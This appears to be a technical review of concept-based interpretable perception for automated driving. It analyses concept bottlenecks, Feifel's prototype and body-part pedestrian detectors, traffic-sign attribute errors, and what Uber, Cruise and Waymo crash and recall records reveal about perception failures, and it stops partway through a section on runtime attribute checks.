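In an ordinary linear label predictor, the weights are fixed after training. Here a separate branch computes the weights from each image. Suppose "Traffic light is red" has a value of 0.9 in two images. If its weight for "stop" is 3 in one image and 0.5 in the other, it adds 2.7 to the "stop" score in the first and 0.45 in the second. A reviewer who has only the attribute values cannot tell these cases apart. The training discourages weights that change sharply when the features change slightly, but the image still influences the answer through the weights.

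Sawada and Nakamura also trained a plain concept bottleneck on the 21 reasons, but it predicted the actions less accurately. One pair of images shows a possible cause. Both have the reason "Obstacle: car", but the correct action is only "stop" in one and "stop", "left" or "right" in the other. If f receives identical hard attributes for the two images, it has to give the same answer to both, so at least one answer will be wrong. Soft values might differ between the images, but only by carrying more information than the fact that a car is in the way. Sawada and Nakamura regard such labels as ambiguous and suggest using video. The list of reasons may also leave out something a driver would need, such as the obstacle's position. Lee and colleagues call a set of concepts complete if it is sufficient for the task, and describe choosing such a set as a well-known challenge for these models.

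*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses a much longer list that needs no hand labelling. Its attributes are 643 short scene descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway", collected from the language model GPT-3.5 and the scene notes in nuScenes. A pretrained model measures how similar each video frame is to each description, and that similarity is the attribute's value. A second network uses these values over a series of frames to predict the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead.

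Without labels, the values are only as reliable as the pretrained model. Echterhoff and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the top three descriptions for 50 samples from nuScenes. The workers judged all three correct in 23% of the reviews and none correct in 9%.

The second network also receives the vehicle's recent speeds, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead, so its predictions do not depend only on the descriptions. The distance to the vehicle ahead rarely changes much within a fraction of a second, so the network could predict it well from the previous distance while making little use of the descriptions. Overlapping descriptions would also make interventions difficult, because an engineer who corrects "a pedestrian crossing" would have to find and correct the similar descriptions that mention a crosswalk or a traffic light. Echterhoff and colleagues mention interventions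 only as future work.

### The bottleneck inside a detector

The networks described so far give their answers for a whole image. A detector has to classify many regions, draw a box around each object and reject the regions that contain nothing of interest. A bottleneck can do only part of this work.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object, has separate class and box heads like those described earlier (*Auto-Context R-CNN*, 2018). So does DETR, a newer transformer-based detector (*Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, 2026). To add a bottleneck, engineers can place the attribute predictor between a region's features and its class, so that each region gets its own attribute values. This requires attribute labels for each box, not just for each image.

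The box branch has to use the full features instead of the attributes, because "triangular" and "red border" do not determine whether the left edge of a sign lies at pixel 410 or 430. If the attributes were the only input, the detector would make the same adjustment to every region with the same attributes, wherever the sign's edges were. The attributes therefore explain the class but not the position, and correcting them cannot move a box that lies too far to one side to count as a match.

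Attributes do not explain which regions the detector selects. The version of Faster R-CNN in *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) keeps the 1,000 proposals with the highest objectness scores, which estimate how likely a region is to contain any object. If no proposal covers a pedestrian, the detector never computes attributes for that person.

Background is the hardest class to handle, because tarmac, sky, hedges and shop windows share no attributes that distinguish them from objects, yet Faster R-CNN treats them all as one class. Engineers could treat any region with none of the listed attributes as background, but the detector would then discard a sign whose attributes g had missed, and could not tell an unfamiliar obstacle from an empty road. It would also mistake a red triangle on an advertising poster for an object. Engineers could instead compute the background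 score from the full features, but then the attributes would not affect whether the detector finds anything in the region, which is the decision a reviewer most wants to understand when a pedestrian is missed.

Training has to change too. With an attribute head, engineers can leave background out of the attribute loss, as Mordan and colleagues did, because no other output uses the attribute values there. In a bottleneck, the class depends on those values, so g also has to learn what to output for background, such as an empty stretch of road.

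Few published detectors contain a bottleneck of this kind, and there seems to be no well-documented one for road scenes. The best-documented recent example is a general-purpose detector. *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies Faster R-CNN to recognise known classes and mark other objects as "unknown". The detector splits each region's feature vector into a part that separates the known classes, a part for what they have in common, and a part for the background.

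A language model suggests attributes that distinguish each pair of known classes, for example two legs or four legs for "person" and "cat". An attribute's value for a region is again the similarity between two vectors, one for the written attribute and one for the corresponding part of the region's features. A linear layer then computes the class from these values alone. Up to this point, the method is a concept bottleneck for each region.

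Having four legs distinguishes a cat from a person but not from a horse, so a detector that has never learned "horse" may well call one a cat. Lv and colleagues therefore add a step that checks the shared attributes. A cat should have all the shared attributes of its class, while a horse has only some of them, and the detector can use this difference to change "cat" to "unknown". However, they found the language model's list of shared attributes incomplete, so they let the network learn more attributes, which have no names. The score for "unknown" uses both kinds, so it can depend on attributes that nobody can interpret. The labels for the shared attributes also apply to whole classes, so a cat with its legs hidden would still be labelled four-legged.

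For the background, the detector models the surroundings and treats a region that doesn't fit them as a possible unknown object. This could be useful on a road, where obstacles can be almost anything, but a reviewer who knows only that a region doesn't fit its surroundings learns little about what the detector found.

Other recent work attaches attributes to parts of an image without producing a class for each box. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) computes attributes for proposed objects and for the whole image, then combines them to predict labels for the image. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) assesses pain in sheep from the state of facial regions, such as a flat ear or a partly closed eye. It compares an ear only with the possible states of ears, which rules out some absurd answers but requires the region to be identified as an ear first. Silicon Austria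 Labs' *Uncertainty estimation for xAI* describes a bottleneck that outlines and classifies individual objects, but it uses images of fridge contents rather than driving scenes.

In pedestrian detection, the background problem is almost the whole task, since "pedestrian" may be the only other class. A bottleneck with the attributes "head", "arms" and "legs" would need a rule for how many must be present. If the rule required two, it would miss a child with only their head visible above a parked car, but if it required only one, a round object on a wall might be mistaken for a head and classified as a pedestrian.

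## How can a pedestrian detector be made to decide from named body parts?

A detector can compare each patch of the image with reference points it has learned in the latent space, instead of applying a fixed rule about how many body parts must be present. A group from the carmaker Opel, the University of Oldenburg and the German Aerospace Center built two pedestrian detectors in this way. The first, which Feifel and colleagues presented in 2021, uses unnamed prototypes as reference points, and the second uses concept vectors for the head, torso, arm and leg. The second detector labels body parts by their distance from these vectors, but it still finds pedestrians and draws their boxes in the conventional way. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) compares both with conventional versions of the same detector.

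### Distances to prototypes

The idea comes from ProtoPNet, a 2019 bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes learned for each species. Feifel and colleagues adapted it so that each prototype stands for the centre of a pedestrian.

Their detector measures the distance d from each grid cell's feature vector to each of four prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. It then turns each distance into a similarity:

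similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + 0.0001))

With the natural logarithm, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of log(1.1 / 0.1001) = 2.40, and a distance of 1 gives log(2 / 1.0001) = 0.69. The constant 0.0001 keeps the result finite for a perfect match, whose similarity is 9.21. The similarities that Feifel and colleagues plot for real street images range from about 0.1 to 0.7, so even the closest feature vectors were at a distance of about 1 from a prototype.

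For each prototype, the detector takes the similarity, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations more similar than usual. It multiplies the four values by learned weights, adds them up, and turns the sum into a confidence with a sigmoid. Suppose the values are 1.5, 0.5, 2.0 and −0.2, and the weights are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The sum is 3.65 and the confidence is 0.97. If the third value fell from 2.0 to −1.5, the sum would be 0.15 and the confidence 0.54. The confidence depends only on the four similarities, because nothing else enters the sum. Separate output units compute the pedestrian's height from the same feature vector.

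Ordinary training would not necessarily place pedestrians near the prototypes, so the group added two terms to the loss. In the dissertation's version of the detector, which uses the negative squared distance as its similarity instead of the logarithm, they are:

L(cluster) = average squared distance from each pedestrian's centre to the nearest prototype

L(separation) = −(average squared distance from each background cell to the nearest prototype)

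Reducing the first term pulls pedestrians and prototypes together. The second term has a minus sign, so reducing it pushes the background away from the prototypes. One prototype could still end up nearest to every pedestrian, leaving the other three unused. To prevent this, Feifel adds a penalty based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The penalty grows when a pedestrian's distances to the four prototypes differ.

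Training separated pedestrians from background. In Feifel's plots for real images, the two groups barely overlap for any of the four prototypes. (One sentence in the 2021 paper states that background lies nearer to the prototypes than detected pedestrians do, but the paper's figure captions contradict it.) However, when Feifel looked up the five pedestrians nearest to each prototype, it was not easy to see what distinguished the four sets.

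The inequality penalty may have contributed to this, since it is smallest when every pedestrian is equally far from all four prototypes. The plotted distances fit that explanation, as they all lie close to the range from 2.42 to 2.44 for every prototype. The detector can work with such small differences because it rescales them before computing the confidence, but a person reviewing a decision can do little with the fact that a pedestrian was 2.43 away from prototype 3.

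### Giving the reference points names

Labelled body parts are the obvious remedy for prototypes that lack names. Feifel's baseline uses them in an attribute head that works on pixels instead of boxes. It predicts how likely each grid cell is to show a head, torso, arm, leg or background, then enlarges these predictions to the size of the image to produce a body-part segmentation, a map that assigns pixels to parts.

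The baseline computes each part's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a feature vector, so vectors for the same part can be far apart. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the network labelled a cell "head" if the first number exceeded 0.5. It would give that label to cells with the vectors (0.6, 0.0) and (0.6, 1.0), which are 1.0 apart, but not to a cell with the vector (0.4, 0.0), which is only 0.2 from (0.6, 0.0).

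*Leveraging Interpretability* (2021), by the same group, introduced the alternative, which the dissertation develops further. This concept-based detector has one concept vector, c, for each of the four parts. For every cell, it computes the squared distance between the cell's feature vector, z, and each concept vector, and turns it into a probability:

distance = Σ (z − c)²

score = β · (mean − distance) / spread + η

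probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The mean and the spread describe the usual distances to that concept vector, and the network learns β and η during training. A cell counts as a head if the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when the score is above zero. Setting the score to zero and solving for the distance gives the critical distance, δ*:

δ* = mean + (η / β) · spread

(The dissertation prints the mean with a minus sign, but its own definitions lead to a plus.) In an invented example, let the mean be 1.0, the spread 0.2, β 4 and η −10. The critical distance is then 1.0 − 2.5 · 0.2 = 0.5:

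| Squared distance to "head" | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.998 | head |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0.12 | not a head |

Background has no concept vector. The detector classifies a cell as background if it is farther than the critical distance from all four concept vectors, so there is no need to find attributes shared by tarmac, sky and shop windows.

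The loss has the same terms as the baseline's, for the boxes and for the segmentation, plus a clustering and a separation term. The clustering term is the average squared distance from each labelled body-part cell to the correct concept vector. The separation term covers cells that a given concept vector should not match, either because they are background or because they show another part:

L(separation) = average of [w · (3δ* − distance)]²

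The weight w is 1 at the critical distance and falls to 0.0001 at three times that distance. With δ* = 0.5, a background cell on the boundary adds 1.0 to the sum behind this average. A cell that is too close, at 0.25, adds about 156, and one at 1.0 adds 0.000025. Training therefore concentrates on background cells that the detector confuses, or nearly confuses, with a body part. Feifel also weights separation from background 100 times as heavily as separation between parts.

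### Why the boxes do not depend on the parts

Like the baseline, the concept-based detector has separate output units for a pedestrian's centre, size and exact position. These units use the same shared features as the body-part branch but do not use that branch's results.

| Design | Basis for detecting a pedestrian | Basis for labelling a head |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation baseline | Ordinary output units | Ordinary output units |
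| Prototype detector | Distances to unnamed prototypes | Does not label parts |
| Concept-based detector | Ordinary output units | Distance to the "head" vector |

Moving the "head" vector after training would change the map of heads but not the confidence of any box. *Leveraging Interpretability* calls the box prediction "non-interpretable". Feifel writes that no module in the network assembles a pedestrian from body parts and proposes such a module as future work, perhaps using methods from pose estimation. The only direct link between body parts and boxes is a rule, applied after the network has run, that discards boxes in which the network found no body part.

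Neither detector fully decides from named body parts. The prototype detector's decision depends on reference points that nobody can name, and the concept-based detector's named reference points do not affect its confidence that a pedestrian is present. To decide from named parts, a detector would need to compute its confidence from the four part probabilities, which would raise the problem of the child with only their head visible above a parked car.

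The box units may still use features that describe body parts, since training shapes the features for both tasks at once. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* describes a method that estimates how much a detector relies on each body part by altering the input image and recording how the output changes. Applying this method to the concept-based detector would give more direct evidence of whether the boxes depend on body parts than any measurement of concept vectors.

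### Is the latent space better organised?

Most of Feifel's evidence concerns the latent space. If the method works, feature vectors of the same body part should lie close together and far from everything else. He tested this on 696 synthetic street images that he had not used to adjust the network's weights. He compared the concept-based detector with the segmentation baseline, which has no concept vectors, so for the baseline he used the average of the labelled feature vectors for each part instead.

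| Score | Better if | Baseline | Concept-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette coefficient | higher | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Feifel's cluster quality, at the median | higher | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index | higher | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | lower | 1.61 | 1.60 |

The silhouette coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a vector's average distance to the vectors in its own group and b is its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, so 0.29, though an improvement, is still far from clean separation. Feifel argues that the coefficient is too strict a measure here, because background vectors need not form a cluster and can lie anywhere between those of the body parts.

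His own score uses the same formula, with a as the distance from body-part vectors to their concept vector and b as the distance from background vectors to it. The median score of 0.85 means that a typical body-part vector is 0.15 times as far from its concept vector as a typical background vector is, compared with 0.48 times for the baseline. Scores improved for all four body parts, rising from 0.43 to 0.85 for heads and from 0.58 to 0.82 for arms.

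Feifel also calculated stricter versions of the score, which compare the most distant body-part vectors with the nearest background vectors. By his definition, the score can only stay the same or fall as the comparison gets stricter. The baseline's score falls from 0.52 at the median to −0.19 at the strictest setting, which uses the 99th percentile of the body-part distances. But the concept-based detector's score rises from 0.85 to 0.91, which is impossible under that definition. Either the calculation or the printed definition must contain an error, so the exact values are uncertain. The direction of the result is more secure, because Feifel's plots show the distances for body parts and background overlapping heavily in the baseline and largely separate in the concept-based detector.

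The Davies–Bouldin index compares how spread out each group is with how far it lies from the group it most resembles. It hardly changed, although Feifel counts it among the results that confirm the improvement. This may be because body parts became much easier to tell from background but not from one another. That would fit the loss, which puts far more weight on the background.

### How much these scores can prove

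The clustering term of the loss reduces the distances from body parts to their concept vectors, and the separation term increases the distances from the background to those vectors. The scores measure these same distances, so a better score shows that training achieved its immediate goal and that the result carried over to new synthetic images. It doesn't show that the detector makes better decisions or that a person can understand them more easily.

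Feifel answers that the circularity is partly intended. He designed the network to have a certain structure and then checked whether it did, which an engineer cannot do for a network whose structure nobody specified. This is a reasonable way to verify a design, but whether the structure helps has to be measured separately, and on synthetic images it helped little. Feifel measured the overlap between predicted and labelled body parts on clearly visible pedestrians near the vehicle. With one backbone, the overlap was 91.0% for the concept-based detector and 90.0% for the baseline. With another, the baseline was slightly ahead, at 90.4% to 89.8%.

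The t-tests provide less evidence than they seem to. For each body part, Feifel compared the distances of correctly recognised cells with those of an equal number of random background cells, and found that the means differed significantly at the 0.01 level. However, a cell counts as correctly recognised only if its distance is below the critical distance, so the test compares a group already selected for small distances with one that was not.

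A large sample makes significance even easier to reach. The test statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, so it grows with the square root of the number of pairs. With 250,000 pairs, a difference of 0.006 standard deviations gives a value of 3, enough to pass at the 0.01 level. Each cell covers only 4 × 4 pixels and the images show 11,700 pedestrians, so samples of that size are easy to collect. The test also assumes that observations are independent, but neighbouring cells on the same leg are not. The plots of the distances are better evidence because they show how large the difference is.

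To test robustness, Feifel changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the synthetic images and recalculated the cluster quality. Changing brightness or saturation left the scores the same to two decimal places. Changing contrast lowered the median score by 0.01. Changing hue lowered the median score by 0.04 and the strictest score by 0.11. The brightness result was the least surprising, because training had included images with altered brightness.

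These are mild changes compared with rain, glare or motion blur. The published figures also cover only the concept-based detector, so they don't show whether the baseline would have done just as well. The dissertation includes one photograph with added salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) in which a conventional detector misses the pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle, while the concept-based one, after adaptation to real images, detects them. A single photograph can't establish how often the new design prevents such misses.

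### From synthetic to real images

Feifel worked largely with synthetic images because people have to draw body-part labels on photographs by hand, whereas a rendering program produces them automatically. But a detector trained on rendered pedestrians usually does worse on real ones.

*Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2023) measured this loss on street photographs from Cityscapes. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and labelled body parts, with the plain average of the four parts in the last column. The paper's own averages are higher, for instance 62.1 instead of 52.7, evidently because they include the background, which is easy to get right.

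| Training data | Design | Head | Torso | Arm | Leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled synthetic images | Baseline | 46.4 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 57.9 | 35.9 |
| Labelled synthetic images | Concept-based | 54.6 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 60.9 | 52.7 |
| The same, plus unlabelled photographs | Concept-based | 57.9 | 56.0 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 57.3 |
| Labelled photographs | Baseline | 75.2 | 64.6 | 53.0 | 74.7 | 66.9 |
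| Labelled photographs | Concept-based | 0.0 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 50.0 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that clustering the feature vectors is useful. The concept-based detector recognised every part better, and the loss could not have produced this result directly because neither detector had trained on photographs. The gain was largest for torsos and arms, which often overlap in the image. Feifel repeated the comparison in the dissertation and found a similar gap, 60.1% to 47.9%, for averages that again include the background.

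The third row gives the results after the group adapted the detector to real images. They first trained it on synthetic images, then used a frozen copy to label photographs automatically. A predicted pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 became a positive label, anything below 0.1 became background, and training ignored the cases in between. The detector then continued training on the synthetic images and the automatically labelled photographs together, with clustering and separation terms for both. The group also pasted 50 kinds of texture onto body parts and backgrounds so that the detector would rely more on shape.

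Some of the improvement over the second row came from these changes to the images and the training schedule. With these changes alone, before any photographs were used, the average was 53.2, so adaptation added about four points. In the dissertation, adaptation also raised the median cluster quality on photographs from 0.69 to 0.83.

Automatic labels can reinforce the detector's mistakes. If the frozen copy gives a real pedestrian a confidence of 0.05, training on the photograph teaches the detector to treat that person as background. The thresholds exclude doubtful labels, but they cannot catch confident errors like this one.

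The adaptation also used some real labels. Feifel tested each network after every pass through the training data and kept the version that scored best on the 500 labelled validation photographs from Cityscapes. The final results come from the same photographs, so they are probably somewhat too favourable. A developer without labelled photographs could not have chosen the version this way.

The last row is the hardest to explain. With labelled photographs, which should have made the task easier, the concept-based detector recognised no heads and missed more pedestrians than the baseline. The 2023 paper offers no explanation. Heads cover few cells in a street photograph, so their concept vector may never have attracted a cluster. Feifel notes in the dissertation that other random starting values can lead to a different network, so the failure might not recur. But he trains the concept-based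 detector there with synthetic labels only, so it remains unclear whether the design works reliably when a person has labelled the body parts in real images.

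## What do the attributes show when the network is wrong?

Engineers most need an explanation when a network makes a mistake. The network's attributes may show which step failed, but researchers have published few examples in enough detail to check this. The best ones involve traffic signs. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, trained a concept bottleneck model on traffic signs and examined its mistakes.

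They had in mind a system that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign on a highway. If the network misses the sign, the driver gets no prompt to take over, so this is the error they most wanted to avoid.

### A bottleneck for 43 signs

The photographs come from a public German collection with 43 classes of sign. There also happen to be 43 attributes, which fall into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number (the digits on the sign) and symbol, such as a construction site or an arrow. The researchers wrote one description per class and applied it to every photograph of that class.

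They trained the network sequentially and converted each of the attribute predictor's 43 outputs to a yes or no using a threshold of 0.5. The label predictor is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and these hard attributes are its only input. They chose hard attributes to prevent leakage, accepting that this might reduce accuracy somewhat.

They sorted the test images into what they call an alignment matrix to find out whether labels and attributes are wrong on the same images. An image counts as having the right attributes only if all 43 match the description of its class.

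| | All attributes right | At least one attribute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

At least one attribute was wrong in 342 of the 12,630 images (2.7%). The network mislabelled the sign in 285 of those images (83%) and labelled it correctly in the other 57. Every mislabelled sign had at least one wrong attribute, so an engineer investigating any of these errors can start with the attribute predictor.

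The zero shows only that the label predictor learned 43 descriptions, which a lookup table could also store. When all the attributes are right, every image of a class gives the label predictor the same 43 values, so it has to give them all the same label. For each class, that cell of the matrix could therefore contain either none of the images with correct attributes or all of them. The harder task is predicting the attributes, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues concede that the attribute predictor is still a black box.

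They consider the 57 images with a right label and a wrong attribute particularly critical, because many such cases would suggest that the explanations can't be trusted. In a network with soft attributes, these cases could be a sign of leakage. Here the label predictor had only the attributes as input, so it must have reached the right label from a partly wrong description. Sequential training may have helped it do so.

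The attribute labels in this matrix apply to whole classes, so an attribute counts as wrong if it differs from the catalogue description, even if it correctly describes the photograph. Some of the 342 images may therefore show a sign whose catalogue attributes nobody could have identified from the picture.

### Counting the wrong attributes

A misclassification is either there or not, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues wanted to know how badly the network had failed. They used the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two lists of zeros and ones differ:

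distance = Σ |predicted − true|

The sum runs over all 43 attributes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A distance of 0 means that the whole description is right. The study presents four mistakes in detail:

| Sign in the photograph | Label from the network | Attributes missed | Attributes wrongly reported | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | Construction symbol | None | 1 |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | None | Red border | 1 |
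| Priority road | No entry | Yellow, white border, square | None | 3 |
| Ice or snow | Keep right | White, red border, triangular, ice symbol | Blue, round, arrow | 7 |

The best-performing version of the network missed only one roadwork sign, the one in the table. Like the invented bottleneck described earlier, it missed the one attribute that separates roadwork from yield. The attributes are useful here because an engineer can see that colour, border and shape were right and that the search for the cause should begin with the symbol. They don't show whether the symbol was too blurred to recognise or the predictor had failed to learn it properly.

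The sign that ends an 80 km/h limit has diagonal stripes and no red border. In one image of this sign, the network detected the stripes but also a red border, which the group suggests may have been due to the dark background. The sign that sets an 80 km/h limit has the border but not the stripes, so the network's description differed from each sign by one attribute. The label predictor still chose the correct sign, but a slightly different predictor might have chosen the one that sets the limit. Checking only the labels would have missed the attribute error.

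For the priority-road sign, the attribute predictor returned an empty list. The label predictor must always return one of its 43 classes, and here it returned "No entry". It would return the same label for any image with an empty list, so the label contains no information about this sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues mention shadow and an obstructed view as likely reasons for the empty list. They also propose rules that could flag such a list while the vehicle is driving.

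On the ice warning, the network got every attribute of the sign wrong. The group blame the poor quality of the image. But the three attributes it reported, blue, round and arrow, together describe a keep-right sign. If the predictor judged colour, shape and symbol separately, a bad image would probably produce a less consistent list. The network may have mistaken the whole sign for a keep-right sign and reported the attributes that go with it. One image isn't enough to tell, but the group warn that when attributes nearly always occur together, it is hard to know whether a network has learned each of them.

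### Why the distance does not measure danger

Costa de Araujo and colleagues describe the Hamming distance as a measure of how severe a failure is. For the system they have in mind, the most dangerous of the four errors is the missed roadwork sign, because the driver would get no prompt before the construction zone. Its distance is 1, the lowest possible for an error. The harmless red border also has a distance of 1, while the misread ice warning has a distance of 7. An engineer reviewing the failures from highest distance to lowest would reach the roadwork sign last.

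Part of the difference arises because a wrong colour adds 2 to the distance. When the network reports blue instead of white, it misses one attribute and wrongly reports another. The ice warning therefore has a distance of 7 with errors in four of the five groups. The distance also depends on how many attributes a sign has. If the network reports no attributes, it has failed completely on either sign, but the distance is 3 for a priority-road sign and 4 for a roadwork sign.

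The harm from a mistake depends on what the vehicle does next, so a better count would not solve the main problem. Confusing roadwork with yield is dangerous because only one of them triggers a handover, however similar the signs look. To rank errors by harm, engineers would have to judge all 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions between two classes, or at least those that change what the vehicle does. The Hamming distance is more useful for finding bad photographs in a dataset, as it was with the ice warning.

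Knowing which attribute failed could also make a repair easier. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, 2024) proposes building a traffic-sign classifier from separate modules for the attributes, so that engineers can update one module without changing the whole network. If the classifier missed a roadwork sign because it misread the symbol, they could retrain the symbol module and leave colour and shape alone. They would still have to test the whole classifier again, since the label depends on all the modules.

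### What the Uber software recorded

Public accident records don't seem to contain attribute lists like these. But they sometimes include other properties the software assigned to an object, such as its class or a score, which raise the same question of how much a logged value can explain.

The most detailed record is from the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators reconstructed what the software made of the woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle:

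| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the Uber's lane |
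| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Uber's lane |

The software treated the woman as a new object each time it changed her class, so it usually predicted no movement until she had kept the same class for long enough. She was walking across the road the whole time, and the software had been detecting her for more than four seconds before it determined that she was in the Uber's path.

This sequence explains much of what the vehicle did, and it helped engineers find a repair. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, which engineers could do without knowing why the class had changed. The company also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that the newer software could handle the situation, but it does not show what had gone wrong in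 the old classifier.

The NTSB report gives two accounts of why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. One passage attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. The later analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not treat a crossing there as likely, and it attributes the wrong classes to the general difficulty of identifying objects. IEEE Spectrum's claim that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk fits only the first account. It also conflicts with the NTSB's description of path prediction, which says the software could predict such a crossing for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. The logged classes are compatible with both accounts.

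Attributes from a camera network would probably have come too late to establish what the woman was. Every class in the table came from radar or lidar. In the forward camera recordings, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, first her shoes, then the wheel rims of her bicycle. By then the software had already changed her class several times. Classification was also only one factor in the crash. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

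Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering review found two errors behind the vehicle's attempt to pull over in the 2023 Cruise crash. The vehicle mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, and it failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Together, the errors explain why it tried to reach a kerb it was already beside, but each error needs its own explanation.

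### A low damage score and a utility pole

Recall notices contain similar information, because US manufacturers have to describe a defect even when the repair is only a software update. On 21 May 2024, a robotaxi from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. In the notice, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) by the US road-safety regulator, Waymo lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

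- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

The notice does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. The score is therefore a property of the object, but a person could not check it in the image as they could check "round" or "wooden". The score was also only one of the four conditions. According to Waymo, a hard edge on the map would have been enough to rule out this kind of collision, and the company corrected the software and the map for all 672 affected vehicles.

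The notice establishes that the software gave the pole too low a score, but not why. Its cause field reads "NR", for "not reported", as does the one in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo vehicles that hit chains and gates. Readable attributes could have narrowed the search. If the log had contained "upright pole" and "rigid" next to a low score, the error would have been in how the score was calculated, whereas "soft" or "movable" would have meant that engineers had to look at how the object was recognized. Waymo may well have had such information internally, but the public can't tell from the notice.

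### Construction zones and school buses

A July 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems is close to the situation that Costa de Araujo and colleagues had in mind. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times in April. In May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

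Waymo states that the vehicles in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it gives the reason as prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves unclear whether the fault was in planning, perception or both, and the field for the cause is blank. If the log had shown "cones" and "lane closed" before a vehicle drove in, that would point to the planner, whereas showing neither would point to the perception system. The software update addresses both possibilities and also slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

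Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses shows another part of the reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had determined that the vehicle might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.

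An attribute list for the bus would have been little help with this fault. "School bus", "red lights flashing" and "stop arm extended" could all have been correct, and the vehicle could still have driven on, because it misjudged its own effect on the bus. The notice identifies the wrong conclusion and the release that introduced it, but does not explain why the new prediction method led to that conclusion. In another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software also reported the relevant property but responded inadequately. Vehicles detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop.

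The update did not end the problems with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before the recall and that the NTSB was examining new cases from January 2026. In one case, in Austin, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", according to the NTSB, and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

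Unlike the other notices, the record shows exactly where the wrong value came from. The assistant's answer was much like the interventions Koh and colleagues simulated, except that their simulated person was always right.

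## Can attribute checks catch errors while the vehicle is driving?

A contradictory list of attributes is more useful if software detects it before the vehicle acts on it. A runtime monitor does this by checking outputs while the vehicle drives and flagging those that look wrong. It can test the predicted attributes against a fixed rule, such as "a sign has only one shape", or against the class the detector reported. It also needs a response to a failed test, such as discarding the detection, checking it again in the next image, or passing it to the planner marked as doubtful.

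### Five rules for traffic signs

Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose one rule for each of their five groups of sign attributes. The table applies the rules to two of the mistakes their network made:

| Group | Rule | Priority-road sign, read as "no entry" | Roadwork sign, read as "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main colour | exactly one | none (rule broken) | white |
| Shape | exactly one | none (rule broken) | triangular |
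| Border colour | at most one | none | red |
| Numbers | at most three | none | none |
| Symbols | at most three | none | none |

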